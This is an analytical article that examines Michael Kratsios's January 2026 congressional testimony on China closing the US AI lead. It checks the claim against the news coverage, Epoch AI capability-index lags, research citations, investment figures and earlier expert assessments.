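# Kratsios's January 2026 testimony that China is closing the US lead in AI

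## What Kratsios told the House subcommittee

Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president on science and coordinates technology policy across federal agencies. On 14 January 2026 he testified to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives about the Trump administration's plans for artificial intelligence. He said the US had a comfortable lead in AI in 2020 and that the gap had begun to close by 2024. Six days later a news agency reported this as a warning that China was catching up and a plea for Congress to act. The agency's version differs from his words in ways that affect what a fact-checker needs to verify.

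Kratsios served in Donald Trump's first term as US chief technology officer and then as acting under secretary of defense for research and engineering. The Senate confirmed him as OSTP director on 25 March 2025, according to the hearing's charter, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). He has also invested in and built technology companies, and he was once a visiting scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He spent a good part of the first term trying to talk foreign technology ministers out of buying telecom equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and by his own account he came too late. That experience influences much of what he says about China. He tends to treat AI competition as a contest over whose products the world adopts, as well as whose are best.

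Kratsios testified in January about the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. OSTP led the drafting and oversees the plan's execution. The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. On the plan's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the administration says the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

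Kratsios was the only witness before the Subcommittee on Research and Technology, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chairs. The committee wanted material for future legislation, in particular for renewing the National AI Initiative Act, which has organized federal AI research since January 2021. The hearing charter listed five questions about the plan, its execution and what Congress could add to it, but none about how far ahead the US was or which countries it was ahead of.

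Arguments about national leads in AI rely on a few terms:

- The frontier is the most capable AI models available at a given date.
- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models.
- An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers a model acquires in training) anyone can download, run and modify.
- A closed model is one that users can reach only through its developer's own service.
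- The AI stack is the technology seen as layers, from chips and data centers up to models and applications.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department's AI testing body.

The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025. He gave it several jobs, including leading evaluations of American and "adversary" AI systems, so its duties covered the comparison Kratsios was making. In his opening remarks, Obernolte praised CAISI for a report on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Kratsios talked about CAISI several times that morning, mostly about its work on standards, but never cited its findings to show where the US stood.

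### One sentence, used twice

Kratsios's short written statement in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) is mostly a progress report. He described a review of regulations that hold back AI companies. He promoted the Genesis Mission, a federal program that combines government scientific data with supercomputers and AI to speed up research. He praised the growth of nuclear power and promised a program to export American AI in packages that other countries could adopt piece by piece.

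Kratsios mentioned the gap once, near the end of his testimony, when explaining why the president ordered the plan in his first week back in office. He wrote that American innovators "held a comfortable lead in AI over our closest competitors" in 2020, but that by 2024 "the gap had begun to close significantly". He then wrote that Trump had "restored a spirit of confidence".

That is the whole claim, and it is less specific than it first looks. Kratsios named no rival country anywhere in the statement, and he referred to "competitors" in the plural. He gave no benchmark scores, chip or model counts, sums of money or estimate of the lead in months. He described the leader as "the American innovation enterprise", which could include companies, universities and government laboratories. It could be ahead in published research, chips, finished models or investment, and there is no reason to expect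 all of these leads to grow or shrink together.

"Had begun to close" describes something already under way by 2024. About 2025, the first year of the administration he serves, Kratsios said only that confidence had returned. He did not say whether the gap had kept closing, held steady or widened again. His two dates, 2020 and 2024, were the last full years of Trump's first term and Joe Biden's term, so the sentence compares the gap before and after the Biden years. The comparison may still be accurate, but the dates alone don't show that anything in AI changed at those points.

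Kratsios had used the identical sentence in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 10 September 2025, *AI've Got a Plan* (Kratsios, 2025). He followed it there with a blunter line that is missing from the House version: "We stood in danger of losing our preeminence in this critical technology". He added that the country had also been in danger of losing its "national nerve". It is unclear why he cut this. Because the repeated sentence dates from September, it cannot be a response to anything Chinese developers did in the autumn or winter, so the January hearing is no sign that the White House had seen new evidence of a narrowing gap.

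Kratsios had made similar remarks at an earlier hearing, according to its printed record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). Minutes after describing the US lead as in danger, he told the senators, "We have the best chips. We have the best models." When Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked whether the US could beat China in AI without action by Congress, Kratsios replied that the two branches "must certainly work together".

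### An obvious lead, and a rival "just as fast"

During questions at the House hearing, Daniel Webster, a Florida Republican, asked Kratsios what would happen if the world adopted Chinese standards for AI. Kratsios told the Huawei story, then said the US now had "a very distinct and very obvious lead" at every level of the AI stack, with the best chips, models and applications. He would not say how long the lead would last. He said the administration was trying to keep it, "but the Chinese are running ahead just as fast". The quotations are from *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2026), which the news site Tech Policy Press published the day after the hearing.

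The written sentence that the gap has been closing significantly does not contradict the boast that the US lead is very obvious, because a large lead can shrink for a long time and still be obvious.

"Just as fast" is harder to reconcile with the rest of his testimony, because a gap closes only if the side behind is moving faster. Taken literally, his remarks describe a gap that shrank up to 2024 and was holding steady by January 2026. Suppose, hypothetically, that the US lead was 24 months in 2020, nine months in 2024 and still nine months at the time of the hearing. Everything he said would be true. If the lead had instead fallen from 24 months to twelve and then to four, the written sentence would still be true, but the "obvious" lead would be debatable and "just as fast" would be wrong, because China would be advancing faster. The difference should matter to legislators because in the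 first case something has already stopped the decline, while in the second the lead may not last another year.

Kratsios spoke the phrase off the cuff, so it would be unfair to read too much into it. He may have meant only that Chinese developers are working as hard as American ones and are close behind. His prepared text doesn't show which reading is right, because it stops at 2024.

Kratsios's written statement leaves open whom he had in mind, but his reply to Webster and his other spoken answers show that he meant China. He told Nick Begich, an Alaska Republican, that the countries wanting to build the huge computing clusters that train frontier models were "us, China, and maybe a couple others". When Sheri Biggs of South Carolina asked about Chinese open models, he said that America's competitors release open models because they are behind. Much of what he said about chip exports concerned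 what China may buy. He named no other country as a challenger at the frontier.

Kratsios told the subcommittee that the president had charged him and David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", with drafting federal AI legislation. Kratsios gave no figure for the size of the US lead, but Sacks later did. By June 2026 Sacks had left that post and was warning on television that overregulation could cause the US to lose its lead, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, Fox Business). Readers can check that estimate against models' release dates and scores, but they can't check "comfortable" or "significantly" until someone defines those words.

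Kratsios may have had reasons for avoiding figures. In September he had told senators that the science of evaluating AI models was "certainly not advanced enough", and that advancing it would be his first priority for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. In the House he complained of an "unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a handful of frontier models, when most industries will use smaller ones tuned to a particular job. Both views are defensible, but they are hard to reconcile with a confident statement about how the gap between nations changed over four years, because any such statement depends on some kind of measurement.

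### From testimony to headline

The version that put China at the center was *Trump's Science adviser warns China closing AI gap, urges Congress to act*, which the Indian news agency IANS published on 20 January. Its first paragraph had Kratsios warning that China "is rapidly narrowing" the American lead. His answers make China a fair inference, but "rapidly" is the agency's word, and so is the present tense, at least judging by his sentence about the gap, which he placed in the past.

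IANS also split the key sentence into two quotations and left out "over our closest competitors" without marking the cut. Readers of the article therefore don't learn that Kratsios spoke of several unnamed rivals, and the headline names only one.

A quotation near the end of the article is a more serious problem. IANS quotes Kratsios as saying, "We are at a critical moment", and then that the American AI stack can become dominant worldwide "if we act decisively". Neither statement is in the published transcript. The closest match is his answer to Webster, where he spoke of "a very important singular moment in time" and, a little later, of a "window in time" in which to make the American stack "the dominant stack globally". A reporter probably condensed that answer and presented the result as a direct quotation. In the transcript, the moment was singular because the US was so clearly ahead.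 IANS left out the lead and added a condition about decisive action, which turned a boast with a worry attached into a warning. The article never mentions that Kratsios claimed a lead at every level of the technology.

The article contains other errors that suggest haste. IANS attributes a remark about the national laboratories' fast supercomputers to Kratsios, but Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the full committee, made it. It also attributes Babin's line about research espionage to Obernolte. The agency did correctly quote Kratsios calling fragmented state regulation "anti-innovation", and its account of the export program is broadly accurate. The article is usable as a guide to the hearing's topics but not as a source for anyone's exact words.

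Lima-Strong describes the transcript as lightly edited and asks readers to rely on the official audio when quoting. It contains visible errors, including an answer about state AI programs that is plainly from Kratsios but appears under Obernolte's name. Still, wrong labels and misheard words differ from the loss of two complete sentences, and the transcript matches the written statement on the key sentence. The official printed record, the House of Representatives' *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026, serial number 119-24), is the better authority wherever the wording is in doubt.

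Other reporters emphasized different parts of the hearing. Scientific American described roughly two hours in which Democrats pressed Kratsios on cuts to science agencies and on the administration's drive to limit state AI laws. The American Institute of Physics's science policy news covered Obernolte's plan to give CAISI a legal basis and the objections of Haley Stevens, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, to cuts at CAISI's parent agency. Lima-Strong's list of key moments includes state laws, foreign regulation, government stakes in companies such as Intel, and federal use of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, but not the narrowing gap. IANS returned to its theme that summer in *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026), which presented the administration's research policy as a way to keep the US ahead of China, acknowledging a lead that the January article had left out.

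The headline's other claim, that Kratsios urged Congress to act, is partly right. He asked chiefly for a national framework for AI regulation and support for the Genesis Mission, but he did not present the narrowing gap as the reason Congress should grant them. In his statement, the gap explains why the president had ordered a plan a year earlier. The two chairmen more directly linked American leadership to the duty of Congress. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*, Obernolte called it critical that Congress enact a federal framework and imperative that the framework keep the US in front. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at AI Hearing*, Babin said, "Congress must ensure that America leads in AI."

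### The claim as four premises

The claim that China is closing the US lead and that Congress must respond combines the statement, the answers and the headline. It rests on four premises, and Kratsios's own words support some of them better than others.

1. The US had a comfortable lead in AI in 2020. Kratsios said this in both hearings. To test it, one has to decide what the lead was in, and how far behind a rival must be before the leader can be comfortable.
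2. By 2024 the gap had begun to close significantly. This too is his. It calls for at least two readings on the same scale, one from around 2020 and one from around 2024, and even a clear result would leave open what has happened since.
3. The rival is China. His prepared text does not say so, but his answers leave little doubt, and the question becomes whether China was in fact the closest competitor at both dates.
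4. Congress needs to act. The first three premises could all be true without this one following from them. Somebody would also have to show that the laws, money and infrastructure in question would help the US keep its lead, and that the administration could not get the same result without Congress.

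## Measuring a national lead in points and in months

Researchers measure the distance between US and Chinese models in two ways. The score gap is the difference between the scores of the best US model and the best Chinese model on a test or index at one date. The time lag is the time between a US model reaching a level of ability and a Chinese model first matching it. The two can move in opposite directions, because the lag depends on both the size of the score gap and how fast the leader has been improving.

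On a hypothetical index, the best US model is 12 points ahead of the best Chinese model, and US models have been gaining 12 points a year, so China is one year behind. Some years later, the US pace has fallen to four points a year and the lead has shrunk to eight points. China has closed a third of the gap in points but is now two years behind, because US models took two years to gain those eight points.

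### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to track a lead. Models reach near-perfect scores on most benchmarks within a few years, sometimes within months, and then strong and very strong models get similar scores. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* gives a simplified example in which one test result locates a model's ability to within 0.75 points on a common scale, while a score of 95% on the same test leaves an uncertainty of four points. A gap in percentage points can therefore shrink as both countries' models near the maximum score, even if the trailing country is not catching up.

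The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get around this by merging many benchmarks into a single scale of model ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) set out the original method and applied it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. By mid-2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind, whose models are among those compared, paid for the paper and supplied two of its five authors, though Epoch AI runs the index independently.

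The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. If two models have taken one test, and one of them has also taken a second test along with a third model, the shared results link all three. The ECI does this with a formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A program then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the observed scores. The fit does not use a model's country, release date or computing budget.

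Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which also estimates a range of plausible values for each model. A model needs at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90% to get a score, because results near the extremes provide little information. Epoch AI then scales the scores so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. The size of a point is therefore arbitrary, but ten points should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

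Two accurate reports of the same gap can look different because benchmarks have different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. This ten-point lead on the index is therefore a lead of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

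Measuring ability with one number is a simplification, but some evidence suggests it is a tolerable one. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But Ho and colleagues also found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's models tended the other way. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits ability into four skills for a similar reason. Most people solve abstract puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A national lead could likewise be wider in coding than in mathematics, and the general index would not show it.

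*General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, raises the more basic doubt that benchmark scores may show which of two models is better without showing how much better. If that is right, a gap of eight points has no fixed meaning, and neither does the claim that it has halved. The objection mostly doesn't apply to time lags, because dating when a Chinese model caught up with GPT-4 only requires knowing which of the two is better, and stretching or squeezing the scale would not change that. This is a good reason to prefer months to points, although months have problems of their own.

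### Seven months on average

In January 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months* that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US models include those from Google DeepMind, which the accompanying data list under both the US and the UK. For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese score and measured how long it had been since the leading US model was no better, counting scores within one point of each other as equal.

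In the data behind the comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the top US model, scored 153.99, and Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 145.28, a gap of 8.7 points. Converting that gap into months requires a rate of progress. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Among models without that ability, the frontier had risen by six points a year.

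At 14 points a year, the 8.7-point gap equals about 7.5 months of progress. At six points a year, it would equal about 17 months. The score gap alone is therefore not enough to work out how many months behind the Chinese model is.

The release dates fit the faster pace better. Qwen3-Max's score falls between those of two US models, Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.03), released on 25 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 (146.76), released on 16 April 2025. Those models were 7.8 and 7.1 months old when Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November, and the converted figure of 7.5 months lies between those ages. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports the same kind of bracket, because scores jump with each release and two models seldom have the same score. Counting from the weaker US model overstates the lag, and counting from the stronger one understates it. The paper also reports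 scaling01's preferred measure, the distance between trend lines fitted to each country's best models, which smooths out the jumps but can hide a real change of pace.

A lead in points can't be converted to months at a fixed rate. Epoch AI reported that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven points and three months in October 2025, and by eight points and four months in May 2026. At a steady 14 points a year, those gaps would equal six months and almost seven. The pace of progress in 2024 is also debatable. Ho and colleagues found that progress had nearly doubled its pace, but their best estimate for the start of the speed-up was April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Anyone converting a score gap from the middle of that year has to choose between two quite different rates.

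The 8.7-point gap is also uncertain. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a confidence interval of 151.50 to 159.37 and Qwen3-Max one of 139.81 to 153.20. The overlap doesn't make the models equal, but this pair alone can't settle the size of the gap. Most of the uncertainty is in Qwen3-Max's score. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored almost the same as Qwen3-Max, at 145.05, but its interval of 142.80 to 146.99 lies wholly below Gemini 3 Pro's, so the US lead was real.

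Scores also change as new results come in, because the program fits all models together. By September 2026, Epoch AI had lowered Gemini 3 Pro to 153.06 and Qwen3-Max to 143.82. On the revised scores, the best US model at the time of Kratsios's testimony was instead OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, at 155.07, and the best Chinese model was DeepSeek-V3.2, at 146.47. The gap was 8.6 points, almost exactly what it had been before the revision.

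### The longest lag came first

A lag that averaged seven months over three years could have fallen, risen or stayed the same. Testing Kratsios's claim about 2024 requires knowing when the lag was shortest and longest.

According to Epoch AI, the longest lag ran from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 became the first Chinese model to match it. Epoch AI does not name the models behind the four-month minimum, but its scores and release dates narrow the possibilities. The table below applies its one-point rule to some of the leading US models, using the scores as published in January 2026.

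| US model | Score | First Chinese match | Score | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.76 | DeepSeek-V2 (May 2024) | 125.54 | 13.8 months |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.46 | Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | 129.26 | 4.2 months |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 136.44 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.33 | 4.3 months |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.28 | DeepSeek-R1, updated (May 2025) | 141.75 | 5.3 months |
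| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 144.03 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 145.26 | 4.0 months |
| o3 (April 2025) | 146.76 | None by 14 January 2026 | – | 9.0 months and counting |

Three pairs are about four months apart. The best-known is o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1. *How far behind are open models*, which compares open-weight with closed models benchmark by benchmark, also finds the smallest gap around R1's release. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, would have matched o1-mini a month before R1 did, going by V3's January score. But that score also covered a stronger update from March 2025, and the December version alone later scored only 133.12. Whichever pair produced the minimum lag, its Chinese model came out after DeepSeek-V2, so the longest lag came before the shortest.

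Chinese developers needed almost 14 months to match GPT-4 and about four to match GPT-4o, which supports Kratsios's claim for 2024. A lag can be dated to the US model's release or to when a Chinese model matched it, so GPT-4's could count as the gap of March 2023 or of May 2024. By either method, the lag had dropped to around four months before the end of 2024.

The 14-month figure depends on the one-point rule, because DeepSeek-V2 scored slightly below GPT-4. Without the rule, the first match would be Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, after 18 months. On the revised scores, DeepSeek-V2 falls more than a point short, and the first match is another Alibaba model, Qwen2-72B, in June 2024, after 15 months. In all three versions, the lag for GPT-4 is far longer than the lags that followed.

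The score gap narrowed even more sharply, then widened again. In late September 2023, GPT-4 led Qwen-14B, the best Chinese model that had been scored, by 14 points. When DeepSeek-V2 came out the following May, the best US model, GPT-4 Turbo, led it by less than two. By January 2026 the gap was back up to 8.7 points. Between May 2024 and January 2026, the score gap therefore grew about fivefold while the time lag fell from 14 months to between seven and nine. In May 2024 Chinese developers were more than a year behind despite being almost level in ability, partly because the US frontier had barely moved. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 1.5 points higher than the GPT-4 of 13 months earlier.

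The lag seems to have grown again after the middle of 2025. When Kratsios testified, o3 had been available for nine months, and no Chinese model had matched it on the January scores. On the revised scores, Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, came within a point of o3, which gives a lag of 6.7 months. The first Chinese model to beat o3 was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, more than nine months after o3.

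Kratsios's past tense therefore fits the index fairly well, and better than the present tense in the IANS headline. The lag shortened sharply in 2024 and showed little sign of shortening further by the time he spoke. Two days after the hearing, Epoch AI (2026) itself wrote of Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 closing in on US models only months old, but R1 was a year old by then.

### Years and models missing from the index

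The series begins in January 2023, so it doesn't cover 2020, when Kratsios thinks the lead was comfortable. Epoch AI also dropped the first model from each country, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B, because neither was likely to have been at the true frontier. That leaves GPT-4 as the earliest US model, released more than two years after the period Kratsios was praising.

The index relies on benchmark results that Epoch AI has produced or others have published, so it misses models that developers keep private. The comparison also dates each model from its release, though developers sometimes have a model for months before that. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it the following April. Measured from its announcement, o3 had gone unmatched for almost 13 months when Kratsios testified. Chinese developers may also hold models back, and the index can't show which side does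 so more.

GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, released models from the Chinese developer Z.ai, also had no ECI score in January 2026. A model without a score can't be counted as matching another model, so gaps in testing can make a lag look longer than it was. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that the group prioritizes frontier models, which reduces this problem at the top of the scale but leaves smaller models with less complete coverage.

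The measured lead also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, with too few of the tasks people do at work. Price and speed are left out, though both affect which model a customer picks. The weighting is partly accidental, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Some of the older results come from developers, who may publish only the favorable ones. Epoch AI tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards.

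The seven-month estimate may be too low, because developers can tune a model to do well on well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI reports some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, and nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading US ones are closed. Held-out benchmarks, whose tasks are not public, are harder to tune for, and on these *How far behind are open models* found open-weight models lagging by nearly twice as long as on public ones. Part of that difference could come from how the models are hosted. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should.

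## Was the US lead comfortable in 2020?

In 2020 the US was ahead of China in large language models, private investment and the most influential research, but few people who followed the subject closely thought the lead was safe. Kratsios, then US chief technology officer, had called on the country in 2019 to defend it. There is no Epoch Capabilities Index comparison for that period, so the evidence has to come from older and rougher measures.

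### The first large language models

A large language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest earlier model of its kind. A team led by Huawei published the first Chinese model of that size, PanGu-α, in April 2021, with up to 200 billion parameters. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0 that June, with 1.75 trillion parameters, and Baidu released ERNIE 3.0 Titan in December, with 260 billion.

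By model size, China was 11 months behind, and two months later it had Wu Dao 2.0, which was ten times as large as GPT-3. That second comparison is misleading because Wu Dao 2.0 activated only some of its parameters for each piece of text, while GPT-3 used all of them. Size is also a poor guide to ability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

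The 11-month gap between GPT-3 and PanGu-α was a lag in size, while the nearly 14 months a Chinese developer later took to match GPT-4 was a lag in ability, so the two figures don't show that the US lead grew after 2020. PanGu-α was trained on Chinese text and GPT-3 mostly on English, so a fair test between them would have been difficult even in 2021. The release dates do show that an American company reached this size first, by about a year. Several Chinese organizations followed, as did the South Korean company Naver, which announced a model with 204 billion parameters in May 2021. Kratsios's plural "competitors" therefore fits that period fairly well.

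### Papers, people, money and models

The US lead looks least comfortable in research. According to Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which publishes an annual collection of AI statistics called the AI Index, China had produced more AI research than the US since 2017, and in 2020 it also passed the US in its share of citations to AI journal articles. But Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) also found that the US had more conference papers over the decade, and that other researchers cited them more heavily. AI researchers often publish their most important work at conferences, so the journal figures alone make China look stronger than it was.

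By 2024 China accounted for 20.6% of all AI citations and the US for 12.6%. The US had also slipped slightly behind India in number of publications. These figures don't continue the 2020 series, because the index has since switched databases. They cover only English-language work, and the country of origin is unknown for 39% of the 2024 publications.

The index's count of the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year is more useful for judging influence, though it begins in 2021:

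| Year | US papers in the top 100 | Chinese papers in the top 100 | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 | 31 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 | 24 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 | 5 |

A paper with authors in both countries counts once for each. The US lead nearly vanished in three years. Between 2021 and 2023, the US count fell by 14 papers and China's rose by one. Almost all of China's rise came in 2024, and that year's list is the most likely to change as citations accumulate. Stanford HAI counts Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024, so the table may understate the Chinese total.

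Top researchers are harder to compare. The index counts 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the US in 2025, more than four times as many as in second-placed India, but the data leave out China. In *Is China Beating the US to AI Supremacy?* (2020), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt estimated that American companies employed half of the world's AI "superstars". They also reported that China graduated 185,000 computer scientists a year, compared with 65,000 in the US. The US advantage was therefore in the best people, many of whom it recruited from abroad.

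The US lead in private AI investment has widened since 2020. According to the AI Index, investors put $23.6 billion into American AI companies in 2020 and $9.9 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 2.4 to one. In 2024 the figures were $109.1 billion and $9.3 billion, or nearly 12 to one. These figures understate Chinese spending, as Quartz noted in its summary of the 2026 index, because state-backed "guidance funds" also invest in AI. Even so, it is hard to argue that this lead shrank after 2020. It may also have been quite new in 2020. Allison and Schmidt reported that Chinese startups received five of every ten venture capital dollars invested in AI in 2018, and American firms four.

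The AI Index also counts notable models, which Epoch AI selects for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for being highly cited. The US produced 50 in 2025, China 30 and South Korea five. The index charts national totals back to 2003 but doesn't print the figures for 2020, when the worldwide total was about 50. Much of the Chinese output appears to be recent, judging by the index's tallies by developer. Alibaba produced 25 notable models from 2014 to 2025, including 11 in 2025.

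Comparisons over time need to come from a single edition of the index, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database. The previous edition counted 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024. Comparing that Chinese count with the 30 for 2025 suggests that China doubled its output in a year, but on the revised counts both countries released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. The revised Chinese figure for 2024 must therefore be above 30.

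### What informed people said then

In September 2019 Kratsios told a forum in Washington that America was the leader in AI but that China "is working to catch up" (TechNode, 2019). According to South China Morning Post's *US tech chief*, he said China was narrowing the gap quickly, but this is the newspaper's paraphrase and is stronger than anything it quotes him saying directly. He did say the US must use all its "collective power" to keep its lead.

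In 2019, Kratsios gave more evidence for the US lead than he did in 2026. He cited the number of top American research programs, highly cited scholars and AI companies, and said that American corporations had outspent foreign ones on AI research and development by roughly six to one in the previous year. He argued that comparing government spending was "apples-to-oranges".

Five months later he made that comparison anyway, in a talk at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He said US research on AI and quantum computing had the most highly cited papers, the most private investment and the most government funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Progress on AI and Quantum Computing Will Best China* (2020). His later memory of a comfortable lead matches the tone of this talk much better than the tone of the earlier one.

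Other assessments from 2019 also put the US ahead. *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, which the Center for Data Innovation published just before it hosted the September forum, compared the US, China and the European Union. In that comparison, the US led in talent, research, development and hardware, and China led in adoption and data.

Jeffrey Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI then at Oxford, was more skeptical of China's strength when he testified to a congressional advisory commission that year. Ding thought "national AI capabilities" too fuzzy to assess as a whole and divided them in three ways: by scientific inputs and outputs, by layer of the industry, and by subfield, such as computer vision or language processing. On that basis, China was "not poised to overtake the U.S." in AI technology, according to the summary published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Dividing capabilities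 this way avoids treating success in one field, such as facial recognition, as success in all of them.

Allison and Schmidt reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year later. They called China "a full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and national security uses of AI and thought it was on course to overtake the US within a decade. Much of their evidence, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, concerns products already in wide use. WeChat Pay had 900 million Chinese users, while Apple Pay had 22 million American ones. Chinese teams had taken the top five places in a 2018 facial recognition contest, and the drone maker DJI had 70% of the world market. The contest result is good evidence of technical skill, but the payment figures reflect how Chinese people shop more than who could build the most advanced AI.

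Allison and Schmidt's forecast came with a condition that has held up better than their main claim. They wrote that China would have the advantage if the 2020s were a decade of putting existing AI to use, because it had more data, but that the US would have it if progress came from breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Large language models were probably closer to the second case, and American companies built the leading ones. The paper, dated August 2020, did not include them among the products it compared, though GPT-3 had appeared three months earlier.

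Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018. In September 2020, RealClearPolicy's *US Leadership in AI Not Guaranteed, But Possible* quoted a warning from Schmidt and the vice chairman, Robert Work, that the US was "in danger of losing its global leadership in AI". In its *Final Report* the following March, the commission judged that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the US in the next decade if trends did not change, though the US kept advantages in critical areas. The Washington Times (2021) quoted the commission's description of China as "an AI peer in many areas".

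Schmidt had a part in both documents, so they are not independent opinions. The commission was also arguing for federal spending on non-defense AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which stood to benefit. But others held similar views. Jack Clark, co-chair of the AI Index, told The National in 2021 that the two countries had "become peer nations" in AI development.

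The first premise is therefore half right. The US did lead in 2020, and its lead in language models and private capital was substantial. But "comfortable" is a judgment about how safe the lead was, and the congressional commission, the co-chair of the main statistical index and two prominent strategists were all more worried about that than Kratsios now remembers being. Ding's testimony is the best support from the time for Kratsios's account.

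### What the dates 2020 and 2024 imply

The two dates fall at the end of Trump's first term and the end of Biden's, and the wording around them hints at a cause. Kratsios placed the comparison directly after a sentence about Trump recommitting the country to AI leadership, and introduced it with "The need for renewed effort was clear". "Renewed" suggests that effort had lapsed in between. In the September version, Kratsios traced the first steps to the American Artificial Intelligence Initiative of 2018, though Trump signed the order creating it in February 2019. He told Fox News that the first Trump White House had "redefined national tech policy". A listener could easily conclude that Trump built the lead, Biden let it slip and Trump returned to rescue it, though Kratsios never argued for this in his statement.

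Supporting that conclusion requires knowing whether the gap was already closing before 2020, because if it was, any further narrowing by 2024 may be a continuation of the earlier trend. Allison and Schmidt wrote in 2020 that China had been closing the gap for a decade, which covers most of Barack Obama's presidency and nearly all of Trump's first term. In March 2021, about six weeks after Biden took office, the NSCAI described the US lead as narrowing. In 2017, Trump's first year in office, China's government had announced its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

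The longest lag in Epoch AI's comparison, the one for GPT-4, and the sharp drop that followed it both came during Biden's term. It doesn't seem sensible to credit Biden for GPT-4, or to blame Trump for China passing the US in journal citations in 2020, just because each was in office at the time. A frontier model depends on companies, researchers and computing capacity that take years to build up, and OpenAI, for example, was founded in 2015, when Obama was president.

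A causal argument also has to identify a policy and explain how it narrowed the lead. One candidate is Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Kratsios would have to show that the order, or some other rule, delayed American models or discouraged investment in them. This is harder to show because private investment in American AI grew so much between 2020 and 2024. Biden's restrictions on chip exports to China, meanwhile, were meant to widen the lead.

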